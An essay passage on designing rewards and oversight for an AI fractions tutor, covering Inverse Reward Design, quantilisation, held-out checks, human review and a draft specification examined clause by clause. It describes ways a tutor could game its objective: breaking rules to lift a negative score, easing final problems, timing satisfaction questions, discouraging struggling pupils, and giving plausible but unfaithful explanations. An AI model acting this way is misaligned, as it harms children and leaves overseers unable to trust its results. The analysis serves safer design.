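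"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on a simulated robot crossing a grid. The robot's designer had considered grass and dirt but not lava. Even without a lava sensor, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The software sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robots. For robots using the method, the sorting made it harder to work out which rewards the designer might have meant. Recording each tutoring session only as "engaged" or "not engaged" could similarly make it harder for a tutor to infer what its designers wanted.

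The robot's caution is indiscriminate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A similarly cautious tutor might refuse to use a child's drawing of a dragon to explain fractions because its designers hadn't anticipated it. The system must also consider the true reward, or something close to it, as a possibility. If none of the rewards it considers gives weight to play, no amount of evidence will lead the tutor to protect play. The calculations are manageable on a small grid but would be much harder for open conversation.

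*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by having designers write a separate reward for each of several situations. A teacher could write one for a child who is stuck and another for a child who is bored, and the system would look for an objective that explains both. This covers more situations, but only those that someone anticipated.

The method also depends on what the designers want. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, but a company may have no clear idea of what is good for a nine-year-old. If the company really wants subscriptions, a system that inferred the company's intentions perfectly would pursue them.

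### Optimising less and checking more

A system can also do less damage with a faulty objective if it doesn't maximise it. One method, called quantilisation, starts from ordinary behaviour and chooses at random among the higher-scoring examples. Suppose one in a hundred replies by human tutors merely drills a child for the test. An AI tutor that always chose the top-scoring reply might drill every time. If it instead picked at random from the top-scoring tenth of the human tutors' replies, at most one in ten of its replies would be drilling, even if every drilling reply scored highly.

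This gives up some excellent replies along with the bad ones, and it relies on the ordinary behaviour being good. If half of all replies gave away the answer, the whole top tenth could consist of them. Small risks also add up, so if each reply has a 10% chance of drilling, a conversation of 20 replies has an 88% chance of drilling at least once. A company that then launches whichever version scores highest brings back much of the pressure it removed.

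Another safeguard is to keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks. Macina and colleagues trained their tutor with one judge and tested it with another, on conversations and teaching scores that the reward didn't include. The tutor trained without gates had almost the same simulated learning gain as the one trained with them, but it did clearly worse on one of these checks, an automated comparison with human teachers' replies. On a second set of conversations, from Eedi, it scored slightly higher on the same comparison (74.0% to 72.4%), so a company that used only the Eedi check would have missed the problem.

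A check also becomes less reliable the more often it is used. If a harmful tutor has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a company tries 20 harmful versions, the chance that at least one will pass is 64%. The company can use new questions and limit how often developers see the results, but each new check costs money, and developers will want to train on any measure that predicts learning well.

The remaining safeguard is review by people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing an incomplete objective at regular intervals can work where a fixed one fails. Reviewers should reward whatever would add the most value at the time. When the girl spends four hours on the skill and six on play, an extra hour on the skill is worth more than the hour of play it replaces. At five hours each it no longer is, so parents reviewing her week then would tell the tutor to stop moving hours from play to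 the skill.

The guarantee holds only if the system never gives up play without gaining something in return, changes things slowly relative to how often people review them, and does not interfere with the review. If it could do unlimited damage between reviews, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. A school that reviews its tutor once a year is therefore poorly protected if the company changes it every two weeks.

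Reviewers also need information. Under *Generative AI* (2026), the Department for Education's safety standards for English schools, products should show teachers how long each pupil uses them and how often pupils ask the system to do their thinking. They should also report how personal the conversations are without revealing what pupils wrote. Suppliers should publish a plan for the product's effect on children's development, including which outcomes they will measure and when they will review them. Davies (2026) writes in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many of the January changes to the standards reflect what students said in a consultation.

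Reading the conversations takes far more time. Thirty children with three sessions each produce 90 transcripts a week. If one session in a hundred goes badly and a teacher reads five transcripts a week, she has about a 45% chance of seeing a bad one in a twelve-week term. Parents have fewer transcripts to read, but they may not recognise poor teaching, and some will care mostly about marks.

### A specification for the fractions tutor

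A company could combine these methods in a written specification for the tutor that teaches the nine-year-old fractions. This first draft has one measure to raise and treats everything else as a limit:

1. **Test.** The tutor's score is the child's gain between a test before the first lesson and another three weeks after the last. She takes both on paper, without the tablet, and half the questions use fractions in ways the tutor didn't teach.
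2. **Fading.** In each session, the tutor gives less help on each problem than on the one before, and none on the last.
3. **Time.** No session lasts longer than 25 minutes.
4. **Willingness.** After each session, the tutor asks the child whether she would like another. At least 70% of children must say yes.
5. **Data.** The tutor records only what helps it teach fractions.
6. **Adults.** If the child seems distressed, the tutor tells her to talk to an adult she trusts.

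A tutor that breaks any of rules 2 to 6 scores zero.

Giving a tutor a score of zero for breaking a rule is a mistake, because the change in a child's test score can be negative. A tutor that had confused a child could then raise its own score to zero by breaking a rule. Breaking a rule must therefore score lower than the worst possible test result.

Training takes tens of thousands of conversations, and the company can't wait three weeks for a delayed test result on each one. It therefore has to train on a quicker measure, such as a simulated student's gain with gates against false mathematics and giving away answers, and use children's results to choose between finished versions. Those results can also mislead, because the average gain goes up if a tutor discourages the children who struggle most and they miss the second test. The company should count every child who started and treat a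 missing result as no gain. A teacher or exam board should choose the questions from a set the company hasn't seen.

The tutor could satisfy the fading rule by making the problems easier, so that the last one needs no help. The last problem in each session should therefore be at the standard the child has to reach. But a child who isn't ready would then end every session by failing, so the tutor should be able to work through the problem with her afterwards, provided it records that she needed help.

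A tutor could comply with the time rule and still run six 25-minute sessions in one evening, or stop in the middle of a story to make the child come back. The limit should cover the whole day, and parents should set a latest hour. The session should end as soon as the child has solved the last problem alone, and the tutor should send no reminders.

If the tutor asks a child about her willingness, training will favour asking straight after a joke or an easy success. A child who is fond of the tutor may also say yes to please it. Her teacher should instead ask once a month and compare her answer with the one she gave before the lessons began, since some children already disliked fractions. If her willingness drops too far, somebody should find out why, but training should not reward the tutor for an increase.

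The data rule excludes almost nothing, because a company can argue that a child's moods or friendships affect how she learns fractions. It is safer to allow only a fixed list of data: her answers, her working, the help she received and how long she took. The company should delete this data at the end of the school year. The Department for Education's standards also bar companies from using pupils' personal data commercially, including to train models, unless they have confirmed a lawful basis.

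The last rule does not work for a child who has no adult she trusts. Schools can do better, because the standards require a supplier to confirm the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead before the product is used. The product should then alert staff when a pupil writes something that suggests a risk to her safety. Chantler-Hicks reports in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* that products should also look for signs of distress. At home, parents would have to name a contact, and some children need help because of a parent.

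Handing a distressed child over to an adult interrupts the lesson. If that lowers the tutor's score, training will favour overlooking distress. A separate program should therefore decide when to alert someone, and the interrupted session should not affect the tutor's score. False alarms remain a problem. Suppose one session in a thousand involves real danger, and the program detects 95% of those sessions but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Only about one alert in 22 will then be real, and a busy adult may stop reading the alerts carefully.

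| Clause | After one repair | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Independent questions, every child counted, a broken rule worse than any result | A method she can use after three weeks but has lost by next year |
| Fading | Last problem always at the required standard, with any help recorded | Help from another chatbot |
| Time | 25 minutes a day, a latest hour, an early finish and no reminders | Twenty-five miserable minutes |
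| Willingness | A teacher asks monthly and compares the answer with the child's own starting point | A child who is willing because she has grown attached to the tutor |
| Data | A closed list, deleted every year | Guesses about her reading or mood from ordinary answers |
| Adults | A separate program, a named adult and no effect on the score | Distress she doesn't put into words, and alerts nobody reads |

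The repaired specification still doesn't mention curiosity, or whether she thinks of herself as someone who can do mathematics, so either could suffer. The daily limit protects anything that mainly needs time, like the four hours of play, even if nobody has named it. But it can't protect her from a five-second remark such as "some people just don't have a head for numbers."

### Judgement instead of a formula

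A sceptic could argue from the last column of that table that no formula will be adequate, because further repairs would leave further gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a reward function may not be able to represent even one person's values, partly because some values can't be measured on a common scale.

A good teacher doesn't work from a formula. She wouldn't break off a story to lure a child back, even without a rule against it. Strict rules can also prevent good teaching. A 25-minute limit, for example, would cut off a child who is one step from understanding and should have two more minutes. A company that has followed every rule may also stop asking whether its tutor is any good.

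Language models strengthen this case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people understand speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". A model trained on a great deal of human writing can often make such inferences. If its instructions are to help a child as a good teacher would, it may well infer that ten at night is too late for fractions and that a dragon drawing is welcome.

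I would not want to rely on that alone — 

so a parent might reply, and with good reason, since she can't easily tell whether the model has judged well. Its judgement also comes from training. Developers rewarded some replies over others, so a formula has influenced the tutor even if its instructions contain only principles.

The English standards show how to turn a principle into something people can check. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said AI "must encourage, not spoon feed". Under the standards, a product should show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also record when a pupil clicks to reveal a solution or pastes text into the answer box. Somebody still has to judge what counts as genuine, but a teacher can look at the record and ask why one child revealed 30 solutions in a week.

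Checking a tutor's judgement requires a record of what it did, cases that experienced teachers have already decided, results that the tutor can't influence, and a person with the authority to overrule it. The teachers must mostly agree on the cases, but Google's raters hardly agreed at all on some qualities of a good reply. The tutor's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice.

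Human teachers work under checks like these. Colleagues see their lessons, parents see the exercise books and exam boards set the tests. The checks matter more for an AI tutor because a teacher who misjudges when to stop affects one class, while a popular AI tutor can make the same mistake with a million children.

The tutor can therefore use both rules and judgement. It could run two minutes over the time limit when a child is close to understanding, provided it records each occasion. The teacher could then see how often this happens, and whether the children who stayed longer did better on a paper test three weeks later.
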